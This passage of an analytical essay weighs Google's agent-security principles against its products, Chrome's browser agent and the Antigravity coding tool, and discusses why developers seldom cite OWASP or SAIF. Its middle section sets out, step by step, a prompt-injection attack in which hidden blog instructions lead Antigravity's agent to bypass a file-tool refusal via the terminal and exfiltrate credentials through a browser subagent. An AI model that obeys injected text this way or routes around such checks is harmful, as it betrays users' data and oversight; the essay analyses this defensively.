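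The design itself follows the principles closely. The agent's main model has to read web pages to plan, and Parker says this makes it inherently vulnerable to injection. Chrome therefore adds a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action and no raw page content, so an attacker can't reach it directly through a web page. If the critic keeps rejecting actions, the agent can hand control back to the user.

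Chrome limits the agent's powers with what Parker calls Agent Origin Sets. An origin is roughly one website. For each task, a gating function decides which sites are relevant and sorts them into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe, for example, might read the recipe site but click and type only on the grocery site. The browser doesn't show the model anything from other sites, including ads embedded in a page it may read.

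Díaz and colleagues left open how a system can determine the task without letting an attacker influence the result. Chrome answers this by keeping untrusted web content out of the gating function's input. A page with injected instructions may cause the planning model to request access to the user's bank, but the gating function checks the request against the task before granting it.

Google launched only part of the design, though. The first version tracks a single set of sites, which the agent can both read and act on. In the example, the agent could then also click and type on the recipe site, and an attacker who controlled that site could lead the agent to enter data there.

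Chrome's agent also keeps a work log that the user can follow live, and the user can pause the agent or take over. Its confirmations vary in strength. It asks before opening banking or medical sites, which it identifies from a fixed list. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't see. It "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages. Parker compares this check to Google's other safety classifiers, whose accuracy the team is still improving, so the check can miss cases.

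The post gets a middle grade although it explains how the principles work in practice better than a citation would. Parker does credit other sources by name. He says the critic's design drew partly on CaMeL, research from Google DeepMind, and on the dual-LLM pattern, which separates a model that reads untrusted text from one that can take actions. Perhaps he doesn't name the source of "Agent powers must have limitations" because it is a property the result should have rather than a design an engineer can build.

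Google does mention the principles alongside a product in Chuvakin's article. He writes that Google Cloud offers controls in Agentspace, its platform for business agents, that "follow these guidelines". He lists authentication and authorisation, model safeguards, posture assessment (checking for insecure settings), and logging and detection. He leaves out human confirmation, which he recommended a few paragraphs earlier, but he presents the list only as examples. The article is a newsletter for security executives, not a launch document, but it shows that Google is willing to claim publicly that a product's controls follow its own guidance, at least to readers who buy security.

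### The theft of credentials through Antigravity

Antigravity is the other side of Google's record. In November 2025, soon after it came out, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use it to steal a programmer's credentials. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* and TechTalks' *Prompt injection attack tricks Google’s Antigravity into stealing your secrets* (2025) describe the attack:

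1. The agent reads an implementation guide on a blog, where an attacker has hidden instructions.
2. Following these, it looks for credentials and code in the programmer's project. The credentials are in a file that the programmer has marked as private, and by default Antigravity's file-reading tool refuses to open such files.
3. The agent uses the terminal instead, where a standard command prints the contents of any file.
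4. It adds the stolen data to the end of a web address that the attacker monitors.
5. It tells its browser subagent, a helper meant for testing web applications, to open that address. The request delivers the data.

The third step shows the problem most clearly in OWASP's terms. Google had limited one tool's functionality but had not changed the agent's permissions on the file, so another tool could read it. This is why OWASP advises developers to enforce limits in the system that holds the data.

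Google had published its principles six months earlier. The table sets them beside its two products.

| Principle | Agentic Chrome, as Google describes it | Antigravity, in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Human controllers | A separate model vets each action; the user confirms sensitive steps | The agent obeyed a stranger's blog post |
| Limited powers | Only sites relevant to the task; a fixed check on addresses the model writes | The private file was open to the terminal; the browser opened the attacker's address |
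| Observable actions | A live work log, with a pause button | Agents listed in a manager, with most expected to run unwatched |

The comparison somewhat favors Chrome, because one column is a company's account of its own design and the other comes from an attack that worked. Chrome might look worse if it were attacked in the same way. But Chrome lets the agent open an address that the model has written only if the address is already known and public, which an address with a password just added to the end would not be. Google described this control less than two weeks after the press reported the attack. A similar check in Antigravity's browser would probably have stopped the fifth step.

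Requiring user confirmation might also have stopped the attack. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reports that the agent could run commands automatically when certain default settings were on. PromptArmor pointed out that Antigravity's main attraction is a screen for managing several agents at once, so a user would often be looking elsewhere while one of them followed injected instructions.

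#### How Google responded

Google responded to the risk mainly with a warning that users see when they first open Antigravity. PromptArmor complained that many AI companies choose such disclaimers over fixing the problem. The trust notice that Mindgard quotes similarly warns users that the agent may take unsafe actions, which could lead to the loss or theft of data. Those are the two risks behind Google's principles, but the notice offers none of the remedies.

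Mindgard also found that the notice gives users no real choice. In VS Code, the editor Antigravity is based on, someone who declines to trust a project can still do most of their work in it, but in Antigravity they can't use the core functions. Users who must accept the risk to use the product haven't approved any particular action, so the notice can't count as human approval in OWASP's or Google's sense.

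Google's list of known issues in Antigravity included data theft and hostile code run through the browser agent. According to Willison, this made them ineligible for bug rewards. Companies commonly refuse to pay for problems they already know about, so the exclusion doesn't prove that Google is indifferent. Still, Google treats Chrome's agent very differently, offering up to $20,000 to anyone who breaks its security boundaries.

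The weaknesses weren't new to the industry either. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* traces several of them to Windsurf, an earlier AI coding tool, where they had been known since at least May 2025, the month Google published its principles. One was a tool for reading web addresses that the agent could call without asking for approval. An injected instruction could make the agent open a file of secrets and send them out through this tool.

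Google fixed some flaws in Antigravity, but seven months after PromptArmor's report the agent still had access to untrusted content, private data and an outbound channel. OECD's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026) records that in April 2026 researchers disclosed a way to break out of the sandbox through the file-search tool, and that Google fixed it. In June 2026 Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, hid instructions in a web page's title, disguised as a corrupted log from an automated build and the steps to recover from it. Their attack took a different route from the one PromptArmor reported, using the agent's ability to read web pages, read secrets through the terminal and display images in the chat.

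One argument for Google's approach is that a coding agent has to run commands, and programmers choose one because it can work alone. Embrace The Red suggests letting customers configure the tool to suit their own tolerance for risk, and Díaz and colleagues describe limited powers in the same way. Much then depends on the defaults, because few users change them. Willison advised giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. That works, but the programmer then has to set the limits on the agent's powers that Google's paper expects its developer to set.

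### What Google tells other developers

Google cites OWASP's criterion when it advises other developers. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, a page in Google's guidance for Android developers, opens under the heading "OWASP Risk Description" and calls excessive agency a critical vulnerability. Its recommendations closely follow OWASP's, including the warning against tools that can run any shell command. On phones, this means an app should hold as few Android permissions as possible and always show a confirmation dialog before risky actions such as deleting data, buying something, sending a message or changing critical settings.

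The page also gives examples of what can go wrong on a phone, where a hijacked model might send text messages, make calls or repeat a heavy task until the battery runs down.

Google's own products don't all follow this advice. The Android page says apps should "always" get approval for messages, while Chrome's agent will "try" to. Antigravity's agent has a terminal, although the page warns against open-ended shell access. Part of the reason is that most app makers are adding one narrow function, while Google is selling general-purpose agents.

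But Google has shown that even code execution can be confined. In its example of a refund agent, which Help Net Security describes, model-written code runs in a sandbox with no network access and a five-second time limit. Google tells developers to treat such rules like software contracts, with automatic tests that rerun whenever the prompt or the model changes. A programming agent that had to download packages couldn't work under the same limits, though it could be restricted to a list of approved sites.

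The Help Net Security report doesn't mention SAIF or the three principles, so even Google's advice to builders doesn't always reach readers under those names. Android's page is still the clearest evidence that Google's staff know OWASP's criterion and consider it sound, so if the trust notice in Antigravity doesn't refer to it, that isn't because Google is unaware of it.

### What a disclosure index records

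Grading launch documents one at a time is slow, but the AI Agent Index already collects what developers disclose about their agents under common headings, with links and archived copies of its sources. Its entry *ChatGPT Agent* has headings for technical guardrails, sandboxing, the agent's conduct on the web and its connections to outside tools. Under guardrails, the entry lists training against prompt injection and the decision to switch off memory, both taken from the system card. It also records that businesses can connect their own tools through MCP, a permission question the card does not settle. An entry that draws on several documents therefore gives a customer more information than any one of them.

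Where the compilers found no statement, they say so, as in the entry on web conduct, "None found specific to ChatGPT Agent". This is also the right way to report a missing citation, because it describes the public record and leaves open what the company does internally.

An index of this kind could easily add a heading for the frameworks a developer names. Customers would gain more from headings that match the criteria directly and list which tools the agent has, what access each tool gets, and which actions go ahead without approval. Outsiders would then have the facts they need to apply the frameworks, even if developers didn't name them.

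### Why the names are missing

The simplest explanation is that the frameworks are design advice for people who build systems. None of the three bodies certifies products or offers a mark for them, so a developer gains no official standing by citing a framework. The Android page fits this explanation, since Google wrote it for builders and used OWASP's name in a heading. A customer choosing an assistant has probably never heard of excessive agency.

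This doesn't account for the Chrome post, which is full of technical terms and clearly addresses people who know browser security and would understand a reference to SAIF. Parker may have been crediting the sources of particular mechanisms, and a principle as general as limited powers isn't the source of any one mechanism.

Company rivalry does little to explain the missing citations. OpenAI might not want to advertise Google's framework, but it is a founding member of CoSAI and could cite that group's principles instead. CoSAI approved them three days before the ChatGPT agent card came out, too late for that document, but they were almost a year old when ChatGPT Work appeared. None of the developers owns OWASP, which has described excessive agency since 2023.

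Another explanation is that developers' existing safety processes respond to the capabilities of models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's safeguards fit each model's "capability profile". Under such a process, a new model triggers tests and a long document, but a new connection to a user's mailbox may trigger neither, even though it can matter more to that user.

Capability frameworks can register the effect of tools when the tools make a model more capable. When experts from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent, they found it about as good as the earlier o3 model on tasks that didn't require gathering and comparing many sources, and better on those that did. OpenAI also reasoned that gains which look minor individually can together push a model over a threshold. Tools can add up in the same way. An assistant that gains a calendar one month, a browser the next and permission to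 send mail in a third may never have a launch that looks important. A capability framework won't detect this unless the tools also make the model better at something dangerous, which reading a stranger's email doesn't do.

Fear of liability may affect how developers word these documents, but it is probably not the main reason they don't name the criteria. If a company wrote "this feature meets OWASP's criterion", a customer could quote the claim after a theft, and vague terms in the criteria, such as "high-impact", would make it hard to defend. The caution in these documents is consistent with that concern. Google called its principles "aspirational", and Parker's agent will "try" to pause. But no developer in the sample gives liability as a reason, and some evidence points the other way. OpenAI published figures showing that ChatGPT agent failed a third of its tests on one kind of data theft,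 which would help a plaintiff more than a reference to OWASP would. Chuvakin told customers outright that controls in Agentspace follow Google's guidelines.

The design-advice and capability explanations together account for most of the pattern. They also suggest that it will last, because developers have little reason to cite the frameworks at a launch unless a customer, insurer or regulator starts asking for it.

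### Whether a citation would help

Perhaps outsiders shouldn't want developers to cite the criteria at all. Google wrote SAIF, yet its own product Antigravity still handed over a programmer's credentials. If the trust notice had said that the product followed SAIF, that would have been worse than saying nothing, because some users would have relied on it.

Test results are harder to fake than statements of good intentions. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent shows that it was better than the older browsing agents at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages, but slightly or somewhat worse than the best of them on two kinds of attempted data theft. A customer could respond, for instance, by not logging the agent in to her mailbox yet. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when an attacker typed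 into the chat and higher ones when the attack arrived through tools and outside content. Someone considering ChatGPT Work needs to know the higher rates, because that agent spends its time reading outside content.

Published tests also have gaps. OpenAI's prompt injection results for ChatGPT agent cover the model alone, without the monitors and restrictions around it, so they probably overstate the danger of the complete product. Companies also choose what to test and what to release. Parker writes that Google runs automated attacks against Chrome's agent and uses the success rate to judge every engineering change, but does not give the rate, which would have been more informative to customers than the name of any framework.

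Tests also tend to miss unneeded tools and permissions, which OWASP's criterion is good at finding. A benchmark of malicious web pages won't show that an agent has a delete permission it never needs, because the agent may behave correctly throughout the test. To find it, someone has to list the agent's tools and permissions and compare them with its job.

A citation would be useful if it came with that list of limits. Instead of saying that Antigravity follows SAIF, Google could publish a page that lists what each limit covers and what enforces it. Under private files, Google would have had to write that the file-reading tool refuses to open them but the terminal can still do so. A programmer who read this before installing Antigravity would have seen the gap, and the Google employee who wrote it very likely would have too.
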